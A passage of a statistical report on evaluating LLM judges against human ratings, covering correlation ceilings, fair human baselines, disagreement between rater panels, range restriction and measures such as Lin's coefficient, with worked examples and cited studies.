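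A fairer comparison would correlate each manager with the mean of the other 15. One can estimate the result from the published figures. A single rater correlates with true quality at the square root of that rater's reliability, and a panel mean does so at the square root of the panel's. Because their noise is independent, the correlation between them is the product:

*one rater against the mean of k others* = √(*reliability of one* × *reliability of k*)

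If 0.158 is the reliability of one manager, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.74 for 15 managers and 0.75 for 16.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One manager with another (reported) | 0.16 |
| One manager with the mean of the other 15 (estimated) | 0.34 |
| The judge with the mean of all 16 (reported) | 0.72 |
| A perfect judge with the mean of all 16 (estimated) | 0.87 |

The judge still does better than a typical manager, but its correlation is about twice as high, not four and a half times.

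Even this estimate is rough. The managers gave mostly high scores, so many were tied, and the ties probably lowered the correlations between individuals more than the correlations with the mean, which is more finely graded. It is also unclear whether the pairwise correlations pool the four qualities, as the judge's 0.715 does.

The sample is also too small to establish how large the judge's advantage is. The 40 observations behind the 0.715 come from ten decisions rated on four qualities each, and someone who likes a decision may well rate it highly on all four. For actionability alone, the paper reports a correlation of 0.53 with a *p*-value of 0.115, which is what the usual test gives for ten items.

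### Fair human baselines

Researchers who have the individual ratings can measure the human baseline directly. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used 140 English speeches that about 80 trained people had rated. For fluency, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.393 between two raters and 0.621 between one rater and the consensus. The product formula predicts 0.60 for the second figure, so it works well here even for ranks.

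Uehara's automated scorer, which combines speech timing with a language model's rating, reached a correlation of 0.818, higher than 81% of the individual raters. The median rater reached 0.73 and the average was 0.62, so a scorer at 0.65 would have beaten the average but scored below most raters. Noise in the human ratings set a ceiling of 0.99, so correcting for it raises the scorer's result only slightly, to 0.83. This is an upper-bound estimate of the scorer's own performance, and Uehara rightly warns against reading it as the human standard, which is the raters' average of 0.62.

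*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) likewise separates the score of a typical rater, estimated by leaving out one rater at a time, from that of an ideal model. It describes the reliability of the panel mean as the upper bound for the ideal model. Under the independent-noise model, the upper bound is the square root of that reliability, which is 0.75 instead of 0.56 in the three-rater example.

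The human baseline can also be expressed as a number of raters. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) correlated a GPT-5 judge's ratings with the average ratings of 36 participants. The judge's correlation was higher than 29 of the participants achieved against the mean of the others. It was about the same as the correlation for the average rating of two randomly chosen participants, which gives the judge a "rater equivalence" of two. This figure is easier to act on than a coefficient because a team can compare it with the number of ratings per item it would otherwise pay for. Switching to this judge loses precision if that number is five, but not if it is one.

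A fair baseline can reverse a result. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three studies of judges for software engineering, using Krippendorff's α instead of a correlation. The table shows three of its comparisons. For commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, raters scored how well each note explained what had changed and why.

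| Task | Raters | Judge with the panel's median | Agreement among raters | One rater with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 9 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages: why | 6 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages: what | 6 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

In the first two rows, the judge no longer appears to beat the humans once they are also compared with a pooled target. With only 124 pieces of code, the readability gap of 0.12 could be due to chance. He and colleagues also compared the judge with the humans without pooling, by treating it as one more rater. In all nine of their comparisons, two humans agreed with each other better than the judge agreed with a human.

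Comparing an automated judge with human raters only on items where those raters disagreed can make the judge look superhuman, because choosing such items guarantees that the raters will agree poorly. In a study by He and colleagues, agreement among three raters was close to zero on code summaries that all three had scored differently for content, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.41 to 0.45. The researchers therefore put a human in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The human now had a lead of 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

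### Limits of the correction

The derivation holds for Pearson's coefficient. Pieper and Voran leave Spearman's to future work, though the Pearson and Spearman ceilings are nearly equal for normally distributed scores without many ties. Kendall's τ needs its own ceiling. When the Pearson ceiling is 0.75, a perfect judge would have a τ of only 0.54, so dividing an observed τ by 0.75 would make a judge look much worse than it is.

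Corrected values can also exceed 1. If the estimated reliability is 0.25 and the observed correlation is 0.55, the correction gives 1.10. Either figure may be off by chance, or the automated judge may have been trained on the same ratings and share their noise. Values above 1 are most likely when reliability is low. The ceilings calculated for *Right Order, Wrong Scale* range from 0.14 to 0.40, so an observed correlation of 0.20 would become anything from 0.50 to 1.42. A value above 1 is a sign that the reliability estimate is wrong or that the noise is not independent, and capping it at 1 would hide the problem.

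Errors that raters share have the opposite effect and raise reliability. If everyone on the panel misreads an instruction in the same way, similar raters will all repeat the mistake, so the reliability calculation treats it as part of true quality. A reliable panel is therefore not necessarily the right one. Narayanan found two reliable panels that disagreed about the same summaries.

Spearman's full formula also divides by the square root of the judge's reliability. Suppose the judge in the three-rater example gives somewhat different scores each time it runs, and two runs correlate at 0.80. Correcting for this too would raise the judge's correlation with the human ratings from 0.47 to 0.52. But 0.52 applies to scores averaged over a very large number of runs. If users will run the judge only once per item, its randomness will affect the scores they get, so only the noise in the human ratings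 should be corrected. If they plan to average five runs, the validation study should do the same.

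## When groups of raters value different things

The ceiling calculation assumes that any other panel would define quality the same way as the first. SummEval lets us test that assumption because two kinds of people rated all 1,600 of its summaries.

The three experts had each written about automatic summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Fabbri and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, and gave them the same instructions as the experts. They averaged each group's scores for every summary and found that the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0.

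The experts and the crowd rated summaries of the article about the royal guard differently. One summary got 5.0 from the experts on all four qualities, but only 3.4 to 3.8 from the crowd. Another contains the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency, since its facts were right. The crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2 for the same qualities.

Narayanan asked how this affects the measured quality of an automated judge. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and every comparison used the same set of its scores.

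| Pearson's *r* | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' mean | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge with the crowd's mean | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts' mean with the crowd's mean | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the mean of the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

If coherence scores were normally distributed, the judge would order about 69% of pairs as the experts did and 51% as the crowd did. A researcher would call the judge useful if they had only the expert ratings, but discard it if they had only the crowd ratings.

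The crowd's ratings aren't random, as the bottom row shows. The reliability of their mean was 0.82 to 0.83, depending on the quality being rated, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts' mean.

### What each panel's ratings respond to

To find out what the crowd was rating, Narayanan calculated the shares of variance in each panel's ratings that lie between systems and between articles. Each share is called η² (eta squared). In the constructed example below, two systems have each summarised two articles.

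| Summary | Experts' mean | Crowd's mean |
|---|---|---|
| System A, article 1 | 4 | 5 |
| System A, article 2 | 5 | 2 |
| System B, article 1 | 1 | 4 |
| System B, article 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance between systems | 90% | 10% |
| Variance between articles | 10% | 90% |

The experts' ratings have a variance of 2.5. Their averages for the two systems are 4.5 and 1.5, each 1.5 from the overall average of 3, so the variance between systems is 1.5², or 2.25, which is 90% of the total. The crowd's ratings depend mostly on the article. The correlation between the two columns is exactly 0, even if both panels would give the same ratings again.

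The real ratings follow a weaker version of this pattern. The ranges cover the four qualities.

| | Variance between the 16 systems | Variance between the 100 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowd | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| Judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Expected from random scores | 0.9% | 6.2% |

Even random scores produce some variance between groups, because group averages differ by chance. The crowd's ratings separate the systems no better than random scores would, but they vary with the article. Crowdworkers apparently responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article share, perhaps how interesting or easy to follow the story was.

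A ranking of the 16 systems based on the crowd's ratings would therefore be mostly noise. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) also found, in the same data, that experts agreed with one another about how the systems ranked on relevance much more than crowdworkers did. It concludes that only experts are suitable raters. Narayanan argues against this conclusion because the crowdworkers measured something consistently and the study can't show which panel was right.

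### Which explanations remain

Larger judges predicted the crowd's ratings little better than smaller ones when Narayanan tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' own mean predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the largest judge did.

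Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers let their overall impression of a summary influence all four scores. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* offers some support. The average agreement between scores for two different qualities, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. But α also falls when scores differ in level, and the experts scored fluency and consistency much higher than coherence. Using ordinary correlations, Narayanan found a smaller difference, with 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts. Even if the crowd's scores did reflect an overall impression, that impression should still match the experts' overall impression, but the correlation between the two panels' overall averages was only 0.07.

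Summary length does not explain the crowd's ratings either, as its correlations with them ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

Expertise is an obvious remaining explanation, but the two panels also followed different procedures. Only the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores. Before that round, they agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers did (0.41 against 0.49). Seeing the scores may have led the experts to a shared interpretation that the crowdworkers had no chance to develop.

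Narayanan also used only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, whose wording differed from the raters' instructions. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* partly addresses the reliance on one model family. Its two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed far better with the experts than with the crowd on coherence, consistency and relevance, though not on fluency. However, the summaries and raters were the same as Narayanan's. For evidence from other data, Narayanan cites a 2021 machine translation study by Freitag and co-authors, in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently and some automatic metrics agreed more closely with the professionals.

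More tests would need datasets in which two identifiable groups rated the same items. Narayanan checked 13 well-known datasets and found that only SummEval allowed the full comparison for individual items. Many of the others lack a second group or don't record which rater gave which score.

### Consistent ratings of the wrong quality

Ratings are valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms.

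A constructed example shows why correcting for noise can't reveal a validity problem. Suppose a panel is asked to rate coherence, but 73% of the variance in its mean ratings comes from how interesting the articles are, 10% from coherence and 17% from noise. New raters of the same kind would reproduce the first two parts, so reliability is 0.83. If interest and coherence are unrelated, two perfect judges get these results:

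| Judge | Correlation with the panel | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Measures only coherence | √0.10 = 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Measures only interest | √0.73 = 0.85 | 0.94 |

The judge that rates correctly looks poor, and the correction hardly helps it. The raters' shared response to interest counts as true quality, so the judge that measures the wrong thing looks almost perfect.

The correction is just as uninformative for SummEval. On coherence, it raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 but leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03.

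Agreement among automated judges has the same weakness. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) had seven language models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. The models agreed most on sentiment, with an average rank correlation of 0.85, but their combined sentiment score had a correlation of only about 0.3 with an established measure based on word lists. The word lists may be the worse measure, but we can't tell from the models' agreement. Boustanifar and Mansouri describe agreement between models as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

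Evidence about validity has to come from outside the panel. Narayanan suggests checking whether the human ratings vary with what the researchers want to compare, such as systems. This check can use existing ratings, but ratings can also differ between systems for reasons unrelated to the quality being rated. A more direct check would be to shuffle the sentences in some summaries. If the panel's coherence ratings didn't fall, it would be hard to believe they measured coherence.

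### A good correlation earned through length

Validity problems can also make a judge look too good. If longer summaries tend to get higher human ratings, a program that only counts words will correlate with those ratings.

Fabbri and colleagues included several simple statistics, such as summary length, in their comparison of metrics. Across systems, summary length had a Kendall's τ of 0.43 with the experts' consistency scores, equivalent to putting about 71% of system pairs in the same order as the experts did. BLEU's τ with the consistency scores was 0.07. Length had almost no correlation with the coherence scores, with a τ of −0.03.

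The length of the passages a summary copies word for word from the article correlated even more strongly with consistency, with a τ of 0.65, the third highest of all the metrics. This makes sense because copied sentences are usually true. But the measure doesn't check facts, so it would penalise a system that paraphrased accurately.

Researchers can test for a cue like length with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two sets of scores are related after removing what length predicts in each:

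*partial correlation* = (*r*<sub>JP</sub> − *r*<sub>JL</sub> × *r*<sub>PL</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>JL</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>PL</sub>²))

In a hypothetical example, a judge's scores correlate at 0.45 with the panel's ratings and at 0.80 with summary length, while the panel's ratings correlate at 0.50 with length. Controlling for length reduces the correlation between judge and panel to 0.10, so length accounts for almost all of their apparent agreement. A drop like this does not always discredit the judge, because a longer summary may deserve a higher relevance score for covering more of the article. Relying on length becomes dangerous when it no longer tracks quality, for example after a developer has trained a system to score well with the judge and the system has learned to pad its summaries.

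Narayanan's judge gives higher scores to certain lengths, and length differs considerably between the 16 systems. Removing the effect of length lowered the share of variance in the judge's scores that lies between systems only from 40% to 37%. Length is therefore not the main reason the judge's scores differ between systems, but this calculation doesn't show how much length contributes to the correlation with the experts.

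### When tastes divide within a panel

Raters on the same panel can also want different things. For example, three of five raters might like long stories while the other two like short ones.

| Story, from shortest to longest | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who like long stories | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Each of the two who like short stories | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
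| Panel mean | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Judging by the means, the stories hardly differ, but every rater scored A and E four points apart. A judge that shared the majority's taste would have a rank correlation of 1 with the panel mean and −1 with two of the five raters. If one member of the majority dropped out, every story would have a mean of 3.0 and the correlation with the panel mean would be undefined.

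A reliability calculation would treat this split as noise. Of the ten pairs of raters, four have a correlation of 1 and six have −1, so the average is −0.2, even though each rater may be perfectly consistent. Recruiting more people would make the mean rating more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect anyone's opinion. If researchers know what divides the raters, such as age or profession, they can correlate the judge's scores with each group's ratings separately. Otherwise, they can at least look for items whose ratings cluster at both ends of the scale.

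### Unanimous and contested items

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) recommend sorting items by how much the raters agreed and evaluating the judge separately on each group. Their clearest example uses about 10,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. Five people had labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and its label was the most common one over 20 runs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α.

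| Raters who chose the most common label | Share of items | Humans with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number (all items) | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Under 80% | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge appears to perform as well as the human raters. But it does worse than they do on items people had no doubts about, where disagreeing with the human label is most likely to be a mistake.

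α measures agreement beyond chance, and these labels have no order, so the figures aren't comparable with rank correlations of quality ratings. The human figure of 1.00 is also true by construction, because the researchers selected the items on which everyone agreed. Some of that unanimity is luck. If each of five raters independently has an 80% chance of choosing a given label, all five will choose it 33% of the time, but a sixth rater would still disagree in one case out of five.

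He and colleagues corrected for this in their data on commit messages. They used five raters to select the unanimous items, then compared a sixth rater with those five. Human agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 on how well a message describes what changed, and from 1.00 to 0.76 on how well it explains why. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both. Newer judges also fall short on easy items. On code summaries that all three raters had scored identically for content, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached an α of only 0.52 to 0.68.

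The judges still did better on unanimous items. Claude's agreement with the majority rose from 0.72 to 0.83, though the humans' rose further. Elangovan and colleagues also tested three judges against SummEval's expert ratings for coherence and relevance, and in all six cases Spearman's ρ was higher on the unanimous summaries than on the full set. For Mistral Large 2 on relevance, ρ was 0.71 on the unanimous summaries and 0.54 on the full set.

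The selection effect that makes GPT-4-turbo appear to lead on contested code summaries would make even a random judge appear to lead. On yes-or-no questions where two people disagree, their agreement is 0%, while a coin toss agrees with each of them half the time. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this with simulated random labels. Once enough items were contested, the random labels appeared to match the humans better than the humans matched each other.

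A milder form of the effect appears in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The judge could have reached 68% without detecting anything the experts missed. If two experts agree 58% of the time, a judge that always picked the report most experts preferred would agree with an individual expert up to 70% of the time. With only ten pairs, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

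Splitting the items leaves small groups and several numbers for each judge. He and colleagues therefore propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives more weight to items on which raters agree. The weight is the average distance between a random score and the human ratings, minus the average distance between two human ratings. In their worked example on a five-point scale, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2.0, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0. A judge scores 0 if it is as far from the human ratings as random scores are, and 1 if it is as close to them as the raters are to one another.

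For the question of why a commit was made, the most contested half of the messages receives only 17% of the weight. This weighting is sensible if disagreement is mostly noise, but if disagreement reflects different tastes, the score gives little weight to the messages that would show whose taste the judge follows.

### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

Elangovan and colleagues' other proposal avoids choosing a single correct rating. It sorts items by their median human rating. Within each group, it compares the share of human ratings at each score with the share of the judge's ratings at that score. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

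*divergence* = ½ × sum of *h* × log₂(*h* ÷ *q*) + ½ × sum of *j* × log₂(*j* ÷ *q*)

Here *h* and *j* are the human and judge shares for a score, *q* is the average of the two, and the sums run over all possible scores. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no scores in common. The final figure is an average over the groups, weighted by their size.

In a constructed group of items with a median human rating of 4, 25% of the ratings are 3s, 50% are 4s and 25% are 5s. A judge that always gives a 4 matches the median every time, but its divergence from the human ratings is 0.31 because its ratings don't vary as theirs do. A judge that gives 3s, 4s and 5s in the same proportions as the human raters has a divergence of 0.

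However, that second judge could be assigning its scores at random within the group. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss serious errors on individual items, such as a 4 where every human gave a 1, and they recommend reporting it alongside results for items on which the human raters largely agree.

Plotting the distributions is useful even without the formula. Mistral Large 2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the experts' median coherence ratings. A plot showed that the model never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

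### Items with several defensible ratings

Even a full distribution of answers can misrepresent what people think if the form allowed them only one answer each. Guerdan and colleagues compare this usual format, forced choice, with asking each rater for a "response set" of every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Forty think only "no" is reasonable, and 60 think either answer is. When everyone has to pick one answer, 48 of those 60 pick "no", so the recorded ratings are 88 "no" and 12 "yes". Now suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It should hide this one, because 60 people think "yes" is reasonable. An automated judge that answers "yes" would therefore lead to the right decision, even though it would match fewer of the recorded ratings (12) than a judge that answers "no" (88).

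Researchers can therefore choose the wrong judge when people and models resolve such doubtful cases differently. The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the most extreme case, selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement led to performance 31% worse than selecting one using response sets.

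The same method could work for a five-point quality scale. A rater who hesitates between a 3 and a 4 could mark both, and a judge that gave either score would count as correct. Raters would have to mark reasonably few scores, though, because if a rater marked all five, any judge would count as correct.

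## Narrow score ranges, and measures of spread and level

A correlation also depends on how much the items differ in quality. Almost any judge can rank a gripping story above an incoherent one, but ranking two competent stories is hard, so the same judge gets a lower coefficient on a set of similar items. Statisticians call this range restriction.

*Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) describes a medical study that overlooked the effect of a narrow range. Among 150 diabetic patients, abdominal circumference had a correlation of 0.85 with body mass index. When the researchers split the patients into bands by body mass index, the correlation was weak or absent in the middle bands, and they interpreted this as a fact about people of middling weight. Bland and Altman split a different group of people in the same way. The correlation in that group was 0.82 overall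 and lower in every band, because people within a band differ less in body mass index.

### How a narrower range lowers the correlation

Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with the panel means. Then a linear relationship with the panel means accounts for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in the judge's scores, and the other 64% is scatter. If the same judge scores only items of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of the panel means is halved, the linear part falls to a quarter of its size, from 36% to 9% of the original variance, while the scatter stays at 64%. The correlation falls to √(9 ÷ 73), or 0.35.

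In general, if *r* is the correlation over the full range and *u* is the narrowed standard deviation divided by the full one, the correlation in the narrower set is

*r′* = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

| Correlation over the full range | *u* = 0.75 | *u* = 0.50 | *u* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

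For normally distributed scores, a fall from 0.60 to 0.35 means that the judge orders 61% of pairs correctly instead of 70%.

The formula is for Pearson's coefficient and assumes that researchers selected items by the panel's ratings alone. Other ways of selecting items can lower the correlation more. Suppose researchers standardised both sets of scores, averaged them for each item, and kept only items with similar averages. If this halved the spread of the averages, a correlation of 0.60 would fall to 0, because among items with the same average, a higher score from the judge means a lower one from the panel.

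Both effects probably contributed to a dispute about summarisation metrics. A 2019 paper by Maxime Peyrard concluded that automatic metrics strongly disagree about high-scoring summaries. In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) generated about 419 summaries for each of nearly 11,000 news articles and divided each article's score range into thirds. Kendall's τ between ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, a metric that compares words by meaning, was 0.72 over the full range. It was 0.38 in the low third, 0.45 in the middle and 0.40 in the top, so the two metrics disagreed about as much on low-scoring summaries as on high-scoring ones. Bhandari and colleagues recommend comparing correlations only between bands of equal width. They sorted the summaries by their average score on all six metrics, including the two being compared, which would have lowered the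 coefficients further.

### When "restricted range" is a sound explanation

The explanation is sound if the judge will rate more varied items in use than in the validation study. Suppose a magazine tests a judge on stories that its editors have already shortlisted, then uses it to screen all submissions. The correlation on the shortlist understates how well the judge will screen. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called the same mistake with entrance examinations a "time-honoured fallacy". People judged an exam by how well it ranked the students who had passed it, although its purpose was to separate them from those who failed.

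A narrow score range does not excuse a low correlation if the judge will be used in that range. A developer who uses a judge to choose between four drafts from the same good model needs to know how well it ranks similar drafts. If the correlation on such drafts is 0.35, that is the relevant figure, even if it might reach 0.60 on a wider set. The same goes for researchers comparing the best few systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that metrics had low or even negative correlations with human ratings for pairs of systems with similar scores, and nearly perfect ones for pairs far apart. New systems usually improve on old ones by small margins, so the result for similar systems matters more to most researchers.

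When the explanation is sound, one can estimate the correlation over the full range with the same formula, using a *u* above 1. With *u* = 2, the formula corrects 0.35 back to 0.60. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, attribute this correction to the psychologist Robert Thorndike and say it assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Judges' scores can easily violate both assumptions. If a judge recognises terrible stories but gives all decent ones a 4, the relation is curved, and a correction based on decent stories alone would miss the judge's skill at the bottom of the scale.

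The correction also needs a defensible full range. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that researchers correcting results from employment tests have to know how much ability varies among all the applicants for a job. For a story judge, the equivalent of the applicants is the set of stories it will actually score. Including random strings of words in the "full range" could make the corrected correlation almost as high as the researcher liked. Having people rate a sample of the real submissions is safer than relying on a correction formula.

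A validation set can also be too varied. If its spread were 1.5 times that of the items in use, a correlation of 0.60 on those items would become 0.75 on the validation set. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that this affects its own results. Human raters scored 300 of its 2,500 samples of model behaviour. The researchers had selected those 300 to cover low, middling and high judge scores, and the wider range raises the agreement.

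Narrowing the range also lowers the correlation ceiling, because the items become more alike while the raters stay as noisy as before. If the panel means have a reliability of 0.80 and the standard deviation of true quality halves, reliability falls to 0.50 and the ceiling falls from 0.89 to 0.71. Part of the drop in a judge's correlation therefore comes from this lower ceiling, which applies to any judge.

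### Measures of spread and level

A judge can also create a narrow range by giving nearly everything the same score. The formula offers no excuse for this, since the items differ and the judge fails to show it. Rank correlation barely registers the problem until ties appear, and it never registers scores that are all too high or too low. Four simple measures do:

- **Ratio of standard deviations:** the judge's standard deviation divided by the panel's. A value below 1 means that the judge's scores are more bunched together.
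- **Mean difference:** the average of the judge's score minus the panel's, also called the offset or bias. It shows whether the judge is lenient or harsh overall.
- **Mean absolute error:** the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.
- **Share within one point:** the percentage of items on which the judge's score is at most one point from the panel's.

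Even a perfect judge's scores would usually have a smaller standard deviation than the panel means, because noise adds to the spread of the panel means. The ratio of the judge's standard deviation to the panel's would equal the square root of the panel means' reliability, or about 0.75 for a reliability of 0.56.

Two coefficients combine order, spread and level in one number. Lawrence Lin published the concordance correlation coefficient in 1989:

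*Lin's coefficient* = 2 × *r* × *s*<sub>J</sub> × *s*<sub>P</sub> ÷ (*s*<sub>J</sub>² + *s*<sub>P</sub>² + (mean difference)²)

Here *s*<sub>J</sub> and *s*<sub>P</sub> are the standard deviations of the judge's and the panel's scores. The result is 1 only if every score matches exactly. If the means and standard deviations are equal, it reduces to Pearson's *r*, and otherwise it is closer to 0 than *r* is.

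The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variance between items by the total variance in the scores. In the absolute-agreement version, the total includes any difference in level between the raters. With one judge, one panel mean and many items, this version is almost identical to Lin's coefficient. The consistency version leaves out differences in level, so a paper that reports "the ICC" should specify which version it used.

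The three imaginary judges from the start of this report show how the measures differ. They scored the same five summaries, whose panel means ranged from 3.6 to 4.4.

| Constructed judge | Ratio of standard deviations | Mean difference | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (right order, two points too low) | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0 of 5 | 0.04 |
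| Flat (right order, too little spread) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 5 of 5 | 0.47 |
| Shuffled (right scores, wrong summaries) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 5 of 5 | 0.00 |

Lin's coefficient gives the low and shuffled judges almost the same poor score, although only the low judge's scores can be corrected, by shifting them by a constant. The coefficient is therefore most useful when reported with the mean difference and the ratio of standard deviations, which identify the fault.

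Errors measured in points should be compared with a baseline. A judge that gave all five summaries a 4.0 would have a mean absolute error of 0.24, lower than the shuffled judge's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes such a baseline for ratings of chatbot replies. A predictor that gave every reply the same rating matched the human rating 60.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 46.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

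All three models also gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of the study's seven sets of graded ratings. On one of these, a set of essays by language learners, part of the difference may come from rounding. Nearly 47% of the raters' averages fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up, which raised the average human score by about 0.23 of a level.

Judges can differ widely in level even when their correlations are similar. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. A student's chance of passing would depend mainly on which model the school had chosen. Adjusting each judge's level with only 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed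 most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. In the worst case, it cut the share of wrongly failed essays from 56% to 10%, but it did not reduce the judges' disagreements over individual essays.

### A judge that gave every AI story full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) found problems with order, spread and level in a single study of short stories. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 written by five language models, 20 by each. Human raters and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored all 200 from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including originality, surprise, elaboration (richness of detail) and overall creativity. Neither was told who or what had written each story.

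The first finding is that the judge's rankings agreed only weakly with the raters'. On the human-written stories, τ-b ranged from 0.01 for surprise to 0.31 for elaboration, and was 0.23 for creativity. A τ-b of 0.31 means that the judge and the raters agreed on the order of at least 65% of the pairs that neither side tied. For surprise, agreement was about what chance would produce.

It's unclear how much of this is due to the judge, because the study collected an average of only 2.21 human evaluations per story (441 from 115 people), and Tutone and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed. If a single rater's reliability were 0.20, the expected τ for a perfect judge would be only about 0.41, and 0.31 would be a respectable result. If it were 0.50, the expected τ would be about 0.62, and 0.31 would be half of that. For surprise, we can't tell whether the judge failed to detect something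 readers agree on or whether readers don't agree about what is surprising.

The raters could read each story in English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers, so many of them may have rated an AI translation of a human-written story.

The second finding is that some of the judge's scores had no spread. It gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. This is a ceiling effect, in which so many items get the highest score that the scale can no longer separate them. Human ratings can have one too, as when managers in the business-advice study scored nearly everything highly on one dimension. Here the human scores for the AI stories did vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 for creativity, so the ceiling effect came from the judge. Because the judge's scores did not vary, their correlation with the human scores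 on these six dimensions is undefined. Tutone and colleagues write that the judge's scores "completely failed to correlate" for either kind of story, which does not distinguish these undefined correlations from the weak but positive ones for the human-written stories.

The ceiling also limited the results for human-written stories. The judge gave them an average creativity score of 4.90, so at most ten of the 100 can have scored 4 or lower. If exactly ten had received a 4 and the rest a 5, the highest possible τ-b would be 0.43, assuming no ties among the human ratings.

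The judge's instructions may have encouraged this. They defined a 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality being rated, whereas the human scale ran from "poor" to "excellent". A competent story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent.

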